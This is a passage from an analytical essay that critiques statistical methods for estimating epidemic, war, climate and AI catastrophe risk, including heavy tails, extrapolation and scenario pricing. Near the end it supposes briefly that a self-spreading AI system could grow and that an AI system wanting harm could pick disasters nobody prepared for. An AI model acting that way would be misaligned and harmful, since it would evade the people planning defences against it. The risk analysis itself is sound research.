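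In Corral's likelihood comparison, the power law was competitive with the lognormal only for the 21 epidemics with more than about 350,000 deaths. When Corral included smaller epidemics, the lognormal fit significantly better. The fitted tail index also kept rising with the death threshold, from 0.34 for epidemics above 33,000 deaths to a higher value for those above 350,000. A lognormal would produce this rise, whereas a true power law would give roughly the same index at every threshold.

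The estimated probability of extinction depends heavily on the choice between a power law and a lognormal. If an epidemic has already killed 33,000 people, the chance that it goes on to kill 8 billion is (33,000/8,000,000,000)^0.344, or 1.4%, under Corral's fitted power law. Under his lognormal it is 0.06%, about 25 times lower.

Both fits assign some probability to death tolls larger than the world's population, and neither accounts for modern medicine or travel, so the figures are not forecasts.

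### From conflict deaths to extinction

Grilo (2024), in *Can a conflict cause human extinction?*, extrapolated from recorded conflict deaths to the death of the entire population. The data, from a catalogue compiled by Peter Brecke, are yearly conflict deaths from 1400 to 2000 as a share of everyone alive. Grilo took the worst tenth of those 601 years and fitted all 111 families of distributions in a standard software library. Across the families, the yearly extinction probability had a median of zero and a 95th percentile of about 5%. The median family gave zero either because it had an upper limit or because the probability was too small for the software to represent.

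Grilo considers an extinction risk of 5% a year absurd, because humanity's chance of surviving from 1400 to 2000 would then have been only 4 in 100 trillion. But surviving those centuries is much weaker evidence against smaller risks. The generalised Pareto, the family recommended in extreme value theory for modelling tails, gave a risk of 0.035% a year, and at that rate the chance of surviving all 601 years is 81%.

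Because the families disagreed so much, Grilo put more weight on a second method, which fits an ordinary Pareto distribution repeatedly, each time to fewer of the worst years.

| Distribution and data | Yearly probability of extinction |
|---|---|
| 95th percentile of 111 families, worst tenth of years | about 5% |
| Mean of the 111 families | 0.6% |
| Generalised Pareto, worst tenth of years | 0.035% |
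| Pareto, worst 48% of years | about 0.012% |
| Pareto, years with deaths above 0.1% of the population | about 0.001% |
| Pareto, worst 32 years | 9 in a trillion |

The last figure is more than a million times smaller than that for the worst 48% of years because the tail gets much steeper once yearly deaths pass about 0.1% of the population. The probabilities in the table imply a tail index of roughly 1 for the worst 48% of years and more than 4 for the worst 32 years. Grilo argues that the far tail is the best guide to extinction, says that 32 data points feel like enough, and concludes that the risk is astronomically low.

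These 32 points can't support such a small number, although using the far tail is reasonable in principle. They all lie between roughly 0.6% and 1% of the population, and the fit extrapolates a hundredfold beyond them. Many probably come from the Thirty Years' War of 1618 to 1648. Years of the same war tend to have similar death tolls, and a Pareto distribution fitted to closely grouped values is steep. Clauset and colleagues suggest at least 50 independent observations for a reliable index.

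The death figures for those years are also partly a guess. Old records miss most conflicts, so Grilo scaled the deaths up, assuming that the catalogue captures 4% of deaths in 1400, 10% in 1700 and 90% in 1900. Brecke supplied these percentages at Grilo's request and called them "not much better than a wild-assed guess". For the 1630s, the adjustment multiplies the recorded deaths by about 12. Before the adjustment, the worst years were in the two world wars.

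Counting war deaths by year instead of by war also makes the tail look thinner. In Grilo's data, deaths never reach 1% of the population in a single year, but the Second World War killed 3% in total, and a war that ended humanity might also take several years.

The past may also be a poor guide to future risk. Nuclear weapons existed in only the last 56 of the 601 years, and advanced AI in none of them. Grilo replies that weapons improved throughout the period without producing a heavier tail, and that it would take extraordinary evidence to raise the risk from AI, biological or nuclear conflict by so many orders of magnitude. That reply would be strong if the starting figure were secure. Suppose an analyst is 99% sure that the Pareto distribution for the worst 32 years is right, but sees a 1% chance that new technology has raised the yearly risk to 1 in 10,000. The overall risk is then about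 one in a million a year, roughly 100,000 times the fitted figure, and almost all of it comes from the possibility that the fit no longer applies.

### Losses that cannot exceed the world population

A Pareto distribution with a tail index below 1 has an infinite mean, but no war can kill more people than are alive. Cirillo and Taleb start from this contradiction. They collected data on 565 conflicts since the year 1, each with more than 3,000 deaths, and scaled the deaths to today's population. The tail was so heavy that the mean at first seemed infinite.

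An example shows what a ceiling does. Suppose conflicts that kill at least 10,000 people follow a Pareto with a tail index of 0.7, and 500 of them are on record. The largest would typically have killed about 72 million, close to the toll of the Second World War. If we count anything above a ceiling H as exactly H, the mean is

mean = (m^α H^(1 − α) − αm)/(1 − α)

| Most deaths possible | Mean deaths per conflict |
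|---|---|
| 80 million | 0.47 million |
| 800 million | 0.96 million |
| 8 billion | 1.94 million |

Each tenfold increase in the ceiling on deaths roughly doubles the mean. With a ceiling of 8 billion deaths, about 30% of the mean comes from conflicts that kill everyone, although only one conflict in 13,600 does so. A record of 500 conflicts has a 96% chance of containing no such conflict. If the largest conflict on record killed 72 million people, the recorded average would be around 455,000 deaths, less than a quarter of the true mean.

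For this reason, Taleb warns in *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020) against using the observed average of war deaths as an estimate of the true average. The tail index is easier to estimate, so Cirillo and Taleb calculate the mean from the fitted tail instead. They call this the shadow mean and find that it is at least 1.5 times the sample mean.

They don't simply cut the distribution off at the ceiling. They first stretch the scale so that the ceiling moves to infinity. If y is the number of deaths and the minimum is small compared with H, the stretched value is approximately

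z = −H ln(1 − y/H)

The transformation hardly changes the figure for a war that kills 1% of the population, and it raises 19% only to 21%. But it raises 50% to 69%, 99% to 461%, and 100% to infinity. An analyst can fit an ordinary heavy-tailed distribution to the transformed values, z, and then convert back. Taleb and Cirillo (2015), in *On the shadow moments of apparently infinite-mean phenomena*, explain that they can use extreme value theory because the transformation is smooth, and that a sudden cut-off would not allow this.

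The two treatments give similar mean death tolls, 1.94 million with the sudden cut-off and 1.74 million if z follows the Pareto from the example, but very different probabilities of extinction. With the sudden cut-off, each conflict has a 7 in 100,000 chance of killing everyone. With the stretched scale that chance is exactly zero, because z is never infinite, although the chance of killing more than 99% of people is still 2.5 in 100,000. No recorded war helps to choose between the treatments, so the method is better suited to estimating average deaths than the probability of extinction.

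Cirillo and Taleb dealt with unreliable records more carefully than most researchers. Estimates for China's An Lushan rebellion in the eighth century centre on 13 million deaths, but Cirillo and Taleb think the real number could be a tenth of that. They repeatedly drew each conflict's deaths at random between the lowest and highest estimates, and the tail index barely changed. Their results also held when they assumed that a third of the events were missing. These checks address errors in the record, but they can't show that the tail keeps its shape beyond 19%. It might steepen there because the last survivors would be scattered and hard to reach, or flatten if some weapon could reach everyone.

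### The dismal theorem

In the war example, the heavy tail came from data. In 2009 the economist Martin Weitzman showed that a heavy tail can also come from not knowing a quantity's variance, even when the quantity is Gaussian. He was writing about climate change, but the argument applies to any danger with a short record.

Suppose x is Gaussian with a mean of zero and an unknown variance, and n past observations have an average square of s². Each possible variance gives a different bell curve. With a standard prior that favours no particular scale, averaging these curves over the plausible variances gives a Student t distribution:

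f(x) ∝ (1 + x²/(ns²))^(−(n + 1)/2)

Far from the centre, this falls like a power of x, with tail index n. The first section showed the same effect for waiting times, where uncertainty about the rate turned an exponential distribution into a power law. With ten observations, the chance that x exceeds 10s is about 8 in 10 million. If the variance were known to be s², the chance would be about 8 in a trillion trillion.

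Whether the expected loss is infinite depends on how fast the loss grows with x. Three observations are enough to make the expectation finite if the loss grows like x², but no number is enough if it grows like e^x, because an exponential eventually outgrows any power of x. Weitzman's loss grows exponentially because his uncertain quantity is the logarithm of future consumption, and he makes the usual economic assumption that an extra dollar is worth more to poorer people, without limit as consumption approaches zero. The expected value of an extra dollar in the future is then infinite, a result known as the dismal theorem. Taken literally, the theorem implies that people today should give up almost everything to make sure that a little is left in the worst case.

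Weitzman did not take the infinity literally. He set a minimum level of consumption, linked to how much society values its own survival, and showed that the expected value grows without limit as that minimum falls.

William Nordhaus, another climate economist, replied that the theorem holds only under special conditions. The uncertain quantity must have a heavy tail, and the value of an extra dollar must rise fast enough, and without limit, as consumption falls to zero. The expected loss is finite if the uncertain quantity has an upper limit or if the loss from the worst outcome is finite. He also objected that an unlimited loss implies society would pay almost any amount to remove even the tiniest chance of ruin, and people plainly don't behave that way. He agreed, though, that the choice of distribution is important.

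Nordhaus is right that bounding the loss makes the expected loss finite, but its value still depends on the bound. If x follows the Student t distribution for ten observations with s = 1, and the loss is e^x up to a ceiling, the expected loss is 2.1 with a ceiling of 22,000, 3.2 with a ceiling of 485 million, and about 330 with a ceiling of 10 trillion. For human extinction, the ceiling depends on whether we count only the 8 billion people alive or also the generations who would never be born, which is a moral question we can't answer with data on past deaths.

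### Thresholds and the tail of AI damage

There is no record of AI disasters comparable to the record of wars, so any argument that AI damage has a heavy tail has to start from a mechanism. Perrier (2025), in *Threshold Crossings as Tail Events for Catastrophic AI Risk*, proposes one based on sudden jumps. Some control quantity, such as computing power, a system's autonomy or the intensity of attacks on it, varies at random. The system stays safe until this quantity passes a critical value, when the safe state disappears and the system jumps to a very different one. The damage depends on the size of the jump.

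Let d be how far the control quantity passes the critical value. Perrier's mathematics allows two kinds of relationship between d and the damage, with very different consequences.

In one model, damage is greatest just past the critical value. Suppose damage equals 1/d², where d is how far the control quantity is past the critical value. Damage then exceeds y only if d is less than 1/√y. If the control quantity is about equally likely to land anywhere near the critical value, the probability of this is proportional to 1/√y, which is a power law with a tail index of 0.5 and an infinite mean. The tail is heavy because the model assumes that damage becomes infinite at the critical value. The model also implies that passing the critical value by a wide margin is safer than barely passing it, which seems strange for most AI risks.

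In the other case, damage grows with the distance d, so extreme damage requires an extreme value of the control quantity, and the tail of the damage depends on the tail of that quantity. If damage equals d², for example, a Gaussian control quantity gives light-tailed damage, while a control quantity that follows a power law with index 3 gives damage that follows a power law with index 1.5. Perrier's main example belongs here, since its state grows like the square root of d, and he gets a heavy tail by assuming that the control quantity has a suitable heavy tail.

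The central theorem mixes the two cases. It assumes that the distance needed for damage y shrinks to zero as y grows, which holds only in the first case, but in the formula Perrier derives, that distance grows with y, as in the second. Perrier uses no data and describes the paper as a study of when heavy tails arise. That makes it useful as a list of things to measure, but it isn't evidence that AI damage has a heavy tail.

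The growth mechanism from the first section would be easier to test. If the damage from a self-spreading AI system grew by 10% a day and defenders had a 5% chance each day of stopping it, the tail index would be 0.5. Security researchers could estimate both rates from smaller outbreaks, although a large outbreak might grow or end at different rates.

### Asking insurers to price imagined disasters

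Records of past losses can't include a kind of disaster that has never occurred. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) proposes filling this gap with detailed fictional scenarios. One team writes a story about a catastrophe, and a separate group of insurance underwriters estimates the catastrophe's yearly rate λ and average loss ξ. The expected yearly loss is the sum of λξ over all scenarios and observed kinds of event. The teams then repeat the exercise with new stories.

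The idea comes from a US government programme for terrorism insurance. In one exercise, the programme asked insurers to estimate their losses if a car bomb containing radioactive caesium exploded at a particular street corner in Atlanta, with the wind blowing to the northeast. Carpenter and colleagues sketch an AI version in which a terrorist uses a model to design a nerve agent and spreads it through the New York subway.

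Suppose underwriters give one scenario a yearly chance of 1 in 200 and a loss of $50 billion, and another a chance of 1 in 10,000 and a loss of $20 trillion. The expected losses are $250 million and $2 billion a year. An analyst who doesn't use scenarios, and has a 40% chance of thinking of each one, would on average miss 60% of the total, or $1.35 billion a year. By Carpenter and colleagues' derivation, avoiding this gap is the main statistical benefit of their method.

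Carpenter and colleagues allow for errors in the underwriters' estimated losses, but assume that these errors average zero. Nobody can check that assumption for events that have never happened. If the true rate of the second scenario is 1 in 1,000, its expected loss is $20 billion instead of $2 billion. The terrorism exercise is little help here, because it is mainly about how large the losses would be, not how likely the attack is. Underwriters have much more experience adding up damaged buildings and medical bills than estimating the rate of an unprecedented attack.

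The model also assumes that catastrophes arrive as a Poisson process and that their average loss is finite. A Pareto distribution with a tail index below 1 has an infinite mean unless the analyst caps the loss. The proofs use the moment-generating function, which is infinite for every heavy-tailed distribution, including the lognormal. The formula for the average loss doesn't need this function, but the formula for the variance requires a finite variance. Reporting only λ and ξ would not describe the tail, so it would be better to ask underwriters for several quantiles of each loss.

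Keeping the writers separate from the underwriters is sensible, since people who have just invented a vivid disaster may overestimate its chances. But a more detailed story is less likely to happen exactly as written, so the underwriters have to price a whole class of similar events. Two teams may define that class differently. If the classes overlap, the sum counts some losses twice.

Carpenter and colleagues acknowledge that real catastrophes may trigger one another, and that storytellers tend to imagine disasters like those they already know. They also raise a problem terrorism insurers may recognise, which is that an AI system that wanted to cause harm could avoid the scenarios people had prepared for and choose one nobody had imagined. They therefore suggest keeping some scenarios secret, though fewer outsiders could then check the underwriters' estimates.
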